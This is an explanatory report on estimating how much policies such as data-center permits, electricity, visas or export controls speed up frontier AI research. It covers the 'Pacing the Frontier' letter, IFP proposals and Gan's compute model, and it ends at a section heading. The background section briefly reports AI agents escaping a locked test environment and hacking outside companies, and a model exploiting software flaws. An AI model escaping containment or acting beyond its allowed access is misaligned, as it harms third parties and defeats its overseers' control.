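# Assessing policies that could accelerate frontier AI capabilities research

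## What it means for a policy to speed up frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, including those that companies use only internally. Capabilities research is work that enables AI systems to do more, as distinct from work that makes them safer or applies existing systems. Governments and AI companies affect the speed of this research through many policies, often while pursuing other goals, such as cheaper electricity, skilled immigration, open science or an advantage over a rival country. A policy accelerates frontier AI if it makes a given level of capability arrive earlier than it would have without the policy.

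People disagree about whether speeding up frontier AI is good, bad or too small to matter. In August 2026, for example, a think tank answered a call for tools to pace AI research with recommendations that included more electricity and more data centers for AI.

### The open letter and the IFP report

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE, in *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), counted 1,134 signatories on the first day, and the total later passed 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI research, which is the use of AI systems to develop further AI systems. Pacing means controlling when developers build AI above a given capability level.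 The signatories wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people can understand or control them. They also wrote that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone.

*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) places the letter in the context of the preceding months. In April, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos had found and exploited flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June, the company called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies.

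The signatories asked for the ability to pace frontier AI development, not for an immediate slowdown. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) endorsed the letter and stressed that people could sign it whether or not they thought the time for pacing had come. The signatories' views varied. Dean Ball of OpenAI said he did not know whether or when a slowdown would be necessary, while Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that survival depends on coordinating one. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the request. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the danger of human extinction from AI, thought the wording much too mild.

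The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, replied to the letter on August 6. IFP (2025) had described its work as accelerating and shaping scientific, technological and industrial progress, so it was not an obvious ally for people who wanted to slow AI development, but its staff took the letter seriously. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) read the letter as claiming that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that an option to pace is a good response. They found empirical support for the first claim and judged the other two hard to measure but impossible to rule out.

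They also expected that if the risks began to materialize with no plan in place, frightened politicians would turn to crude measures, and they cited the proposed ban on AI data centers as an example. They therefore wanted preparation to start early and offered 23 recommendations they called low-regret, meaning that the measures would have little downside even if the assumptions behind them proved wrong.

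Most of the 23 proposals deal with transparency, government expertise, technology for verifying agreements, and defenses against cyber and biological attacks. Seven are meant to extend the United States' lead, measured in months, over its nearest rival. Two of these would have Congress secure enough electricity for AI and ensure that companies can build data centers. On their face, these two would increase a main input to the research that the signatories wanted to be able to slow.

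One reader of Fist and Khan's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* objected that extending the US lead would presumably mean continuing to accelerate capabilities work inside the companies, which seemed to contradict the rest of the framework. In *Import AI 468* (Clark 2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic who had signed the letter, saw no such conflict. He compared AI development to a car with an accelerator and no brake, and welcomed the whole list as a way of adding the missing pedals and instruments. Which view is right depends on how more power and more data centers would affect the research itself.

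### The inputs to capabilities research

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists data, algorithms and compute as the three technical inputs to AI capabilities. Compute covers the chips, data centers and electricity used to train and run AI systems. People with the right expertise combine the three. Money is also an input, since it pays for these people and the technical inputs.

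| Input | What it contributes | Policies that can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Runs experiments, trains systems and serves users | Building permits, grid connections, chip subsidies, export controls |
| Algorithms | Turn compute and data into capability more efficiently | Publication norms, security rules, protection of trade secrets |
| Researchers | Supply ideas, write code, choose experiments | Visas, training programs, research grants |
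| Data | Provides the material from which systems learn | Copyright and privacy law, access to public records |
| Money | Pays for everything above | Tax credits, government contracts, loans |

These inputs can partly substitute for one another. Researchers developed the transformer, the neural network design behind modern language models, with about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had. A better algorithm of this kind has the same effect as more chips.

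Governments can influence compute more easily than algorithms or data. As Sastry and colleagues point out, a large data center is hard to hide, its capacity is easy to measure, sellers can refuse to supply chips to a particular buyer, and only a few firms carry out the crucial steps in chip production. Algorithms and data are easy to copy, and one developer's use of them doesn't reduce what is available to others. This is why many proposals that could speed up or slow down AI concern buildings, power lines and chips.

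A policy has to work through several steps before it leads to an earlier AI system, and its effect can shrink at each one. Take a rule that lets a data center connect to the grid a year sooner. The company has to fill the building with chips. It then divides the new compute between serving customers, safety work and capabilities research, and only the part that goes to capabilities research allows more experiments and larger training runs. If chips are scarcer than power, the earlier connection achieves little. If the company would otherwise have found power elsewhere, most of the gain would have happened without the rule. Sastry and colleagues expected governments to find it harder to speed up AI as private investment in compute grew. That expectation applies more to subsidies than to permits, because a company with plenty of money may still lack permission to build.

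### Three effects that "acceleration" runs together

People who say a policy speeds up frontier AI may mean that it makes a capability arrive earlier, makes progress faster during a critical period, or spreads existing systems more widely. One policy can have any mix of these effects, and they can differ greatly in value.

Two milestones can illustrate the difference between date and pace. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses a system that fully automates coding and a later system that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In one example, it puts 18 months between them at full speed. Suppose that, with no new policy, the coding system would arrive in January 2028 and the expert-level system in July 2029. A policy that made both arrive three months earlier would leave the 18-month interval unchanged. A policy that made only the expert-level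 system arrive three months earlier, in April 2029, would cut the interval to 15 months. Both policies accelerate the expert-level system by the same amount, but only the second reduces the time companies and governments would have between the milestones to cope with rapid change.

The AI Futures Project considers time late in that period the most valuable, because the danger of going too fast is greater then and because more capable systems can help with safety research. It criticizes its own proposal for a fixed limit on research compute because most of the time gained would fall at relatively low capability levels. The same reasoning suggests that a steady increase in compute would mostly shorten the earlier, less dangerous stretch. But infrastructure seldom arrives steadily. A power plant approved now supports more compute only when it opens years later, which may be in the middle of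 the critical period.

Diffusion, the spread and use of existing capabilities, is separate from advancing the frontier. A hospital that adopts a current model benefits even if no better model ever appears. Fist and colleagues at the IFP base their version of pacing on this distinction. Under their proposal, if automated AI research crossed a preset danger threshold, government would encourage companies to move compute and staff from the riskiest research to serving customers, developing applications, making AI safer or strengthening society's defenses. A new data center could then widen diffusion without bringing the next frontier system any closer.

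Without a requirement on how compute is used, companies choose for themselves, and according to the IFP the leading ones now use more of their compute to develop the next generation of models than to serve current ones commercially. The AI Futures Project has suggested reversing that split by law, for example by reserving 70% of compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research that companies would have to publish. Even then, some of the benefit would go toward advancing capabilities, because customers' payments finance more chips and companies can train new models on records of what customers do. The AI Futures Project would therefore have companies agree not to use those records. A claim that a policy only helps diffusion needs evidence about where the compute and revenue end up.

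### Four kinds of proposal

Some proposals increase the inputs to AI development. Tax support for chip manufacturers, for example, lowers production costs, so more chips reach the market. Sastry and colleagues think that government support for chipmaking in several countries has probably accelerated AI already by helping firms cut costs, invest in research and expand.

Other proposals remove obstacles so that companies can use their existing money and equipment sooner. For example, the IFP suggests faster permits for data centers in communities that volunteer to host them. How much this would speed companies up depends on how much slow permitting was holding them back.

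A third group of policies would spread knowledge or models. The IFP wants frontier companies to publish more about the science of AI, including scaling laws, which describe how capability grows with the resources spent on it. Publication tends to help developers who are behind more than the leader, though the leader may move faster if its competitors get closer. Fist and colleagues expect little change in the balance between companies or countries because they think most leading developers in the United States and China already understand such industry-level findings. Releasing a trained model is a bigger step than publishing findings about it, and the IFP treats the two as separate issues. In the same month as the pacing letter, a group led by the chipmaker NVIDIA published a letter supporting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic did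 not sign it.

Finally, some proposals strengthen one developer or country against others. Export controls on AI chips slow AI development in the country that cannot buy them, but they can also speed it up in the country that keeps them. The IFP argues this on the grounds that chips are in short supply, so every chip sold to China is one that American organizations cannot use. Export controls may therefore slow AI worldwide while accelerating it at the frontier, if the frontier lies in the country that imposes them.

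A proposal can fall under more than one heading. The IFP presents its electricity and data center recommendations as ways to strengthen the United States against China, but they work by removing obstacles and adding compute. The mechanism matters more than the stated purpose for estimating acceleration, because a permit reform has the same effect on construction whether its sponsors want to outpace China or lower electricity bills.

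### Why automated AI research raises the stakes

While people do the research, a new data center lets existing staff run more experiments but does not add researchers. Automation removes that limit because a company can use the same chips to run AI systems that do the researchers' work. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that soon after AI can fully automate this work, companies could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today. Software could then improve quickly, because the improvements would not have to wait for factories to make new hardware.

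Automation also increases the amount of progress in a month. Suppose a policy gives research a single head start of one month and has no further effect. Every later capability level then arrives one month sooner, however fast research becomes. But if AI makes research 20% more productive, and progress rises in step, that month contains 1.2 months of progress at the old speed. If AI makes research ten times as productive, it contains ten. Fist and colleagues consider a case in which jumps in ability as large as that of Claude Mythos come every week, so one month would contain about four of them. People who patch software or develop vaccines would lose the same 30 days as before, but those days would matter more. A one-month lead over a rival would also mean a much larger difference in capability.

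Whether research will ever run that fast is uncertain. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop where researchers, forecasters and policy experts disagreed about it. Some expected productivity gains to compound until AI systems did all the work and far surpassed humans. Others thought automation would spread, but each round of improvement would yield too little to drive the next, so progress would level off. Another possibility follows Amdahl's law, a principle from computer science which holds that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI instantly did the tasks that now fill 80% of research time, and people still did the remaining 20% at their old speed, research would go only five times faster. Researchers might also keep discovering new kinds of work that only people can do.

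Which policies matter depends partly on what limits progress once AI writes the code and designs the experiments. If the limit is compute, permits and power plants will speed up frontier AI more than they do now. If it is human judgment, visas for a few hundred exceptional researchers might speed it up more than several new data centers would. If progress levels off for other reasons, neither kind of policy will have much effect.

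Evidence from 2026 does not yet settle the question. The IFP cites a simple forecast by METR, an independent AI evaluator, in which AI performs over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. It also cites conflicting measurements of the effect so far. Anthropic's own benchmarks showed its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while benchmarks from the research group Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August. Toner and colleagues warn that outsiders may get little notice, because a large acceleration could happen inside companies before its results became visible.

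### The order of the assessment

The first step in assessing a policy that could speed up frontier AI is to estimate the size of the acceleration. This depends on how much the policy increases an input to AI development, when the increase happens, how much of it reaches capabilities research, and what companies would have done without the policy. Public argument about AI policy often skips this step, but speeding up frontier AI by two days calls for a different discussion from speeding it up by six months.

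The next question is how valuable that time is, and to whom. If a medical breakthrough arrives a month earlier, it may save the lives of people who are ill now, but safety researchers may have needed that month. Someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology will value the time differently from someone who fears extinction, or from an official whose main concern is China. The assessment has to show each of them what the policy does, judged by their own beliefs and priorities.

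A policy can also have benefits unrelated to the speed of AI research. New power lines serve homes and factories, a visa program changes the lives of the people it admits, and published research can improve oversight. These benefits may outweigh the harm that someone sees in a small acceleration, or a redesigned policy may deliver them without the acceleration.

Whether a policy is uncontroversial depends on whether people who value the time at stake differently would still accept it once they knew how much time that was. Judging this therefore requires an estimate of that time.

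## Estimating how much sooner a policy brings more capable AI

Forecasters disagree by years about when a given capability will arrive, but they have less reason to disagree about how much a policy would change that date. Much of what they are unsure of, such as the difficulty of the remaining research problems, would affect the date equally with or without the policy.

### The steps of an estimate

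Suppose a legislature is considering faster permits for data centers. The sponsors point to announced projects that would add 20% to the compute of the leading AI companies. An assessor can use this claim to estimate, in six steps, how many days sooner the policy would bring more capable AI.

1. State the counterfactual, meaning what would happen without the reform. Perhaps companies will build only half of the announced projects, and would have built half of those on time anyway, under the old rules or somewhere else. The reform then adds 5% to their compute.
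2. Find the input in short supply. If companies are waiting for chips and have buildings to spare, faster permits do little, and the estimate can stop near zero.
3. Estimate how much of the addition reaches capabilities research. A company that divides new compute in the same proportions as its old compute will have 5% more for research.
4. Convert the extra input into research speed. This takes an elasticity, the percentage change in speed that follows from a 1% change in the input. At an elasticity of 0.5, 5% more research compute makes research about 2.5% faster.
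5. Convert the speed into a date, by working out how much sooner the faster research reaches the capability in question.
6. Subtract offsets, which are effects that give back some of the time later or that the first step missed.

The first three steps need facts about construction, supply chains and company budgets. The fourth and fifth need a model of research.

### From compute to days

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, offers a simple one. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built it to study how pacing rules would affect the risk of catastrophe, but the part that describes research works on its own:

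speed of capability growth = productivity × (research compute)^elasticity

Research compute is the company's total compute multiplied by the share it uses for capabilities research. Productivity depends on how capable the company's best system is, since that system helps with the research. With an elasticity of 0.5, a company needs four times the research compute to double its research speed.

Gan's numerical scenario covers the 18 months that the AI Futures Project puts between fully automated coding and the expert-level system. Compute doubles every six months, half of it goes to capabilities research, and by the end research is ten times as productive for the same compute. The scenario can be used to estimate how much sooner the expert-level system would arrive if the company had 5% more research compute throughout.

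Compute that doubles every six months quadruples in a year. The square root of four is two, so growth in compute alone doubles research speed every 12 months. Adding up a speed that doubles every 12 months gives a total, by month T, proportional to 2^(T/12) − 1. Over the full 18 months that comes to:

2^(18/12) − 1 = 1.828

With 5% more compute, research goes faster by the square root of 1.05, or 1.0247. The company is finished when it has done the same total amount of research:

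1.0247 × (2^(T/12) − 1) = 1.828

Solving for T gives 17.73 months. The extra compute saves 0.27 months, or about 8 days.

The productivity term drops out of this calculation because, at any given capability level, the company's systems help its researchers by the same factor whether or not it has the extra compute. The amount of compute-driven research between the two milestones therefore stays the same. The formula also reproduces one of Gan's results. Gan describes a rule that cuts capabilities research from 50% of compute to 7.7% and delays the final milestone by a year, and the formula gives a delay of 12.0 months for those shares.

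If compute did not grow, the saving would be larger: the company would need 18 ÷ 1.0247 = 17.57 months, or about 13 days less. Growth reduces the number of days that a lasting 5% advantage saves because the company does most of its research late in the period, when it has more compute and makes more progress each day.

The saving also builds up gradually. A capability that would have arrived in month 6 comes about 4 days early, and one due in month 12 about 6 days early. When the company with extra compute reaches the last milestone, the same company without it would be 8 days behind and would have covered only about 91% of the distance on Gan's capability scale. At the start of the period, 8 days of progress cover about 0.3% of that distance.

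### How much the elasticity matters

Gan chose the elasticity of 0.5 as an illustration, not a measurement. Repeating the calculation with other elasticities, with the full-speed period held at 18 months, shows which results depend on this choice.

| Elasticity of research speed to compute | Days saved if compute doubles every six months | Days saved if compute stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5 | 7 |
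| 0.5 | 8 | 13 |
| 0.75 | 10 | 20 |
| 1 | 11 | 26 |

Doubling the elasticity of research progress with respect to compute roughly doubles the time saved if compute is constant, but matters much less if compute is growing. A company whose compute doubles every six months adds 5% in about 13 days, so having 5% more compute is like receiving every future delivery of chips 13 days early. This can't save the company more than 13 days, however strongly research responds to compute.

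Other assumptions change the estimate by similar amounts. Lengthening the full-speed period to 36 months raises the time saved from 8 days to 11. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) uses compute growth of about 180% a year for a related model, and using that rate here gives 9 days. For a lasting 5% increase in research compute, a range of 5 to 13 days therefore covers most of the disagreement about this form of model.

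Gan's scenario can be checked against an outside estimate for a much larger change. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an AI-driven explosion in capabilities by a year. In their example of a company's current budget, 64% of compute goes to that research. In Gan's scenario, cutting the share from 64% to 15% gives a delay of about nine months, and starting from Gan's own 50% gives about seven. These delays are of the same order of magnitude as Larsen and Dean's, but the check is only partly independent because Larsen and Dean work with the AI Futures Project's forecasts, from which Gan took the 18 months.

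Gan's equation has no separate term for people, which an assessor needs to evaluate policies on visas or research training. The usual remedy is to multiply by the number of researchers raised to its own elasticity. In Gan's scenario, each lasting 1% gain in research speed saves a little over 3 days, wherever the gain comes from. If a visa program raises the effective number of frontier researchers by 2%, and the elasticity for labor is 0.4 (a value picked only for this example), research speeds up by 0.8%, which saves just under 3 days. The effective number accounts for ability as well as headcount, since ten exceptional people may add more than a hundred typical ones.

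If AI research were automated, more compute would mean both more AI researchers and more experiments, as Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* If AI systems did all the work that people do now, the elasticity for compute would be closer to the sum of the current compute and labor elasticities. With 0.5 for compute and 0.4 for labor, the saving would rise from 8 days to about 11. Bottlenecks, such as slow real-world tests, lower the elasticity toward zero.

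### Anthropic's six-week delay

The method also works in reverse, to estimate how much research a change in the date represents. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. In a statement reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company said the delay would last at least six weeks and was meant to improve security and alignment. It called this "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

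A day later, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gave the AI Futures Project's estimate of the effect. In the project's model, dangerous capabilities arrived a median of only 2 to 3 days later. Lifland thought the true delay was slightly longer.

Six weeks can turn into 2 or 3 days partly because research is much faster at the end of Gan's scenario than at the start. Suppose a company stopped all capabilities research for the first six weeks of the 18 months while its compute kept growing. It would miss research worth 2^(1.38/12) − 1 = 0.083 on the scale used above, where all the research needed to reach the last milestone totals 1.828. At the pace of the final weeks, it could make that up in about 15 days, so even a complete stop would delay the last milestone by about 15 days instead of 42.

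Anthropic continued its research during the delay, as Lifland's estimate assumes. The modeled effect of 2 to 3 days is 13% to 20% of 15 days. Under Gan's equation, this is about the effect one would expect if capabilities research had run 13% to 20% slower for six weeks.

A loss of that size is plausible for a postponed training run. Researchers can keep using the current model, and the chips reserved for the run can do other work in the meantime. The new model will also start from better methods. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a proposal for mandatory waiting periods, annawang (2026) decided against blocking the next round of training because delay creates an "algorithmic overhang", a stock of improved methods that the later run can use all at once.

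The six-week figure is how late Anthropic started one training run, which matters for its position against competitors, while the two to three days are the modeled change in when dangerous capabilities arrive. Neither figure fully captures what Anthropic gave up. One reader of StanislavKrym's post noted that the company was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. Another asked whether it had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. If so, the training run would have started just as late in the counterfactual, and the effect is zero.

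A repeated restriction has very different effects from a single postponement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), also proposed speed limits on using AI to build AI. One is a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help develop its successors, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A 60-to-90-day wait would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

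Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran a version of the same model and found that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The delays exceed the waits because each generation of AI models starts helping with research later, which delays the next generation. They are only about two to three times as long as a single wait because research continues with the previous AI model, which is only slightly less capable.

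All these results come from one family of models, and changing its assumptions can move the forecast dates far more than any of the policies do. In the AI Futures Project's model, AI systems get better at judging whether a gain in testing will hold up in real use as fast as they improve at other kinds of research judgment. When ronbodkin made this skill improve at a sixth of that rate, the arrival of expert-level AI moved from June 2027 to February 2029. Because its dates can shift by 20 months, the model can't predict the arrival of dangerous capabilities to within a few days. It can only be used to compare two runs that differ in the policy alone, and an assessor should repeat the comparison under several assumptions to see whether the gap holds.

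### Would it have happened anyway?

People who work on a capability often say their contribution makes little difference because someone else would soon have made it. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made this argument about a method he had helped to develop, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgments of their answers. He thought other techniques worked nearly as well, and that the more valuable the method became, the more certain it was that other people would have adopted it.

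*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI alignment company Conjecture, disputes the view that small accelerations are excusable. It argues that few researchers worked at the cutting edge and commercial pressure was weak before ChatGPT, so an idea that seems obvious to one group may escape the others for years. It also argues that small early steps compound into large later ones, and that if every safety researcher excused a small acceleration, the accelerations would add up.

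The compounding argument is the weakest of these. Rohin Shah, who had worked on alignment at DeepMind, answered it in the discussion of *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*. If capability grows exponentially, he wrote, compounding adds nothing to the time saved, which is just how long the rest of the field would have taken to make the same progress. He also noted that the "small increase" in Conjecture's graph equaled a third or a half of the time left before catastrophe. Conjecture replied that the graph was only meant to build intuition, and that if a discovery brings in investment today, its effects would have longer to multiply than if it were made later. That could be true of investment, but then the assessor should estimate the extra investment and treat it as an input like any other.

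Shah's question also gives a way to assess the claim that others would have done the work. The answer is a length of time, and it is rarely zero or forever. Suppose an idea makes research 2% faster in Gan's scenario. If no one else would ever have found it, it saves nearly 7 days. If a competitor would have found it three months into the period, the advantage lasts only three months and saves less than a day. Ten such ideas would still save about a week, which is Conjecture's third point. An assessor who discounts each decision separately should therefore also estimate the combined effect of all similar decisions.

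Evidence about rediscovery is limited. Conjecture's main example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. According to Conjecture, a small circle around the game AI Dungeon knew of the technique for a few years before it spread, and this delay drastically slowed progress. Others in the discussion doubted that. One argued that the technique became popular when models became good enough to benefit from it, so wider knowledge of it earlier would have changed almost nothing.

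The argument that someone else would soon have done the same thing is weaker for government policies than for ideas. A rival laboratory may discover the same algorithm next month, but only a government can issue a building permit. Companies can still build in another state or country, buy their own generators, or rent compute from someone with spare capacity. Permit records and construction schedules can help show how often companies do these things and how long they take.

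### Does progress now slow progress later?

An overhang is an unused resource, such as idle compute or an undiscovered way of using existing models, that would let capabilities jump once someone exploits it. Christiano argued that holding back a technique slows progress only for a while, because people underestimate what AI can do and capabilities then rise faster and more abruptly when they find out. By the same reasoning, progress today uses up gains that would otherwise have come later.

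In reply to Conjecture, Christiano thought it very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring forward the overall timeline by only half a year. Progress also depends on growing investment, improving chips, training new researchers and building products. Each of these takes time, so impressive AI can only partly speed them up.

Gan's equation contains a mild form of the same effect. If a company begins the 18 months with the capability it would otherwise have reached a year later, but with no extra compute, it reaches the last milestone about seven and a half months early. It doesn't gain the full year because it has fewer chips for the remaining research than it would have had at that stage without the head start. To keep the full head start, it would need the compute to come early too. A one-month head start brings the last milestone forward by about 11 days.

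The drop from 13 days to 8 in the worked example already reflects the growth of compute on its own schedule, so someone who then halves the 8 days, citing Christiano, partly counts that growth twice. The discount fits better with an estimate that assumes constant compute or simply moves every date forward.

Conjecture rejected the overhang argument. It argued that there is no clear line between clearing an overhang and discovering a new capability, so anyone who clears an overhang also pushes the frontier forward. It added that once developers know a technique, they build it into more powerful models sooner, and no one can say in advance which combination will be dangerous. Shah did not see this as a rebuttal. He wrote that everyone in the debate agreed that faster progress leaves less time for alignment research, and that the claim was only that a smaller overhang is a benefit to weigh against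 the lost time.

Another participant in that discussion said the benefit would be clear only if someone will almost certainly close the overhang eventually and closing it early has no further effect on capabilities. The second condition fails if impressive demonstrations attract more spending, if people gain new insights from using better models for longer, or if closing the overhang was the last step needed to reach highly capable AI. ChatGPT is a difficult case for Christiano's argument because the attention and money it drew to AI may have sped up later progress.

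The data are not enough to tell whether a large advance slows later progress or speeds it up. Researchers at AI Impacts, a group that studies trends in technology, compared past advances in AI and other fields and found that a large advance seemed to have no effect on the later rate of progress. But they described the work as very preliminary and their data set as small.

The size of this offset should depend on what the policy supplies. A clever prompt can spread in weeks once people look for it, so withholding it leads to a sudden gain later, and releasing it early brings progress forward only a little. Power plants take a long time to build. If a permit comes a year late, the electricity that wasn't generated can't be used later, although unused chips and cash might be. An assessor could reasonably halve the estimated speedup from publishing a technique early, and reduce the estimate for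 a power line by much less.

### Is AI already speeding up the research?

The estimates above assume that AI will eventually do much of AI research. If it already does, the critical period may have begun, and policies that take years to have an effect could come too late to matter.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build its successors. He said this was starting to happen across the industry. Amodei sees results that outsiders do not. He was also arguing for a slowdown, and said this trend had helped convince him that one was necessary. But as head of an AI company, he had commercial reasons to oppose one.

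Epoch AI's finding of no speed-up as of August does not refute this account, because Amodei was describing a change only a few months old, and a benchmark of released models would show it after a delay. In November METR published an assessment of AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic, and ronbodkin reports that several writers took it as support for a rapid takeoff. In response, he offers his own model and argues that AI may improve quickly on tasks with a clear score, such as making code run faster, but lag in judging whether a result is useful.

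Faster progress is also weak evidence of automation unless one knows how other inputs changed. In Gan's scenario, growth in compute alone doubles the speed of research every year. A company whose research is twice as fast as a year ago may simply have four times as many chips. To isolate the effect of automation, one would have to compare research with and without AI assistance at fixed compute, or subtract the expected effect of compute growth from the total speedup.

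For a policy that adds 5% to research compute, this uncertainty changes the estimated time saved by only a few days. Doubling the critical period from 18 to 36 months adds about 3 days, and counting AI labor in the elasticity adds about as much. The uncertainty has a larger effect on how much AI capabilities advance in those days, and on whether a project that takes three years to build will open before, during or after the critical period.

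### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count announced capacity as if it were already built. In the permit example, Gan's equation gives an acceleration of about 31 days using the announced 20%, but only about 8 days using the 5% that the reform actually adds. Developers often announce projects before they have secured power, chips or customers, and some propose the same facility in several places while they look for the best terms.

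Treating a single project as a lasting percentage increase in compute also inflates the estimate. The 8-day figure is based on the company having 5% more research compute every month, which requires the policy to keep adding capacity as the total grows. One data center that adds 5% at the start adds only about 0.6% after three doublings of compute, and brings the last milestone forward by about 3 days. A lasting 5% increase that begins in month 12 brings it forward by just under 4 days, so the start date matters as much as the size.

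The estimate depends heavily on who receives the compute and how they use it. In the example, capabilities research began with half of the companies' compute. If all of the new compute went to that research, research compute would rise by 10% and more capable AI would arrive about 16 days sooner. If new compute goes to a company well behind the frontier, it can raise the industry's total without changing when the most capable system arrives, unless that company catches up or pushes the leader to move faster.

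When several measures relieve the same shortage, it is better to estimate the time saved by the whole package, then repeat the estimate with one measure removed at a time. Assessors sometimes add up separate estimates instead, which can mislead because the measures depend on each other. Faster permits, new power lines and cheaper chips might each save 8 days if everything else were plentiful, but a data center needs all three. Where chips are scarce, permits and power lines may save no time until the chips arrive, and the full gain appears only once the last obstacle is removed.

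The last common error is to report a single number. With plausible ranges for the construction rate, the counterfactual and the elasticity, the permit reform might save from a day to several weeks. That range is wide, but it still rules out the claim that the reform would bring powerful AI a year sooner. Calculating it also shows which fact is most worth checking next, which is usually how much of the capacity companies would have built anyway.

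## Deciding what a month of time is worth

In the permit example, eight days are at stake. Having eight more days before a powerful AI system arrives could make a catastrophe less likely or more likely. Safety researchers can use the time to make the system less dangerous, but everyone also remains exposed to existing dangers during that time, some of which a more capable system might have removed. How much the time is worth depends on which effect is larger.

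### Hazard and probability

Hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of a catastrophe at some point in that period is:

probability = 1 − e^(−H)

Here e is about 2.718. A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year adds up to an H of 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11%. H and the probability are nearly equal when both are small, but H is well above the probability when the danger is high. A probability of 75%, for example, corresponds to an H of 1.386. The same extra hazard therefore changes the probability less when the danger is already high. Adding 0.01 to H raises a probability near zero by about one percentage point, but raises a probability of 75% by about a quarter of a point.

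State risk is danger that builds up with every month spent in a given situation. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives asteroid strikes and nuclear war as examples. Step risk is danger that comes with each advance to a more capable system, however long the advance takes. McAleese treats the creation of the first superintelligent AI as a step because the danger jumps when someone builds it. The danger then stops growing because either the catastrophe has happened or the system is safe and can help prevent other catastrophes.

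AI development carries both state risk and step risk, as Gan points out. The state risk is that a model in use can act against its developers' intentions on any day. The step risk comes from training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows. A general slowdown in which nobody learned anything would add months of state risk and leave the step risk unchanged. Delay helps when people use the time to make the next step safer.

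### The condition for delay to help

Suppose a government postpones a powerful system by one month. Three quantities determine the effect:

- w, the state risk of that month, as a hazard
- D, the cumulative hazard of the step ahead
- m, the share of D that a month of safety research removes, which is its safety productivity

The month adds w to the total and takes away m × D. Delay therefore lowers the total when:

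m × D > w

Acceleration lowers it when the inequality is reversed. Gan derives the same condition for a short pause, except that D includes all the remaining hazard, because what researchers learn now also makes later systems safer to operate.

This example uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. Suppose the step carries a 20% probability of catastrophe, which is a cumulative hazard of 0.223. Suppose also that a month of safety research removes 3% of that hazard, or 0.0067, and that state risk is 0.002 a month. A month of delay then lowers cumulative hazard by the difference, 0.0047. Eight days is 0.26 of a month, so eight days of acceleration raises the hazard by about 0.0012, which adds about 0.1 percentage points to the 20% probability of catastrophe.

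If state risk is instead 0.01 a month, a month of delay adds more danger than the research removes, so arriving eight days sooner lowers the probability by about 0.07 points rather than raising it.

In this example, acceleration reduces risk only if the state risk exceeds 0.0067 a month, or nearly 8% a year. To think it does, someone would have to believe that the world faces more than that much danger each year without the new system, and that the new system would end it. Danger that would continue after the system arrives doesn't count, because an earlier arrival does not shorten it.

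The risk from natural disasters is far below that level. McAleese cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that all natural risks together have a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity's future. But the slower safety research progresses, the less other risk is needed to justify acceleration. McAleese guesses that superintelligent AI built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of alignment research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. On those numbers, which he calls very uncertain, acceleration reduces overall risk if a year of waiting adds more than one percentage point of risk from other sources.

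The example also assumes that safety research needs a fixed amount of calendar time, but some of it depends on compute instead. Suppose a policy gives both safety and capabilities research 5% more compute, and both respond to compute in the same way. The company then reaches each level of capability having done the same amount of compute-driven safety research as it would have without the policy. Only work that depends on the calendar, such as passing laws, training inspectors or watching how people use a system, loses eight days. A discovery that sped up capabilities research alone by the same number of days would do more harm, because it would reduce both kinds of work.

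### What Gan's scenario implies

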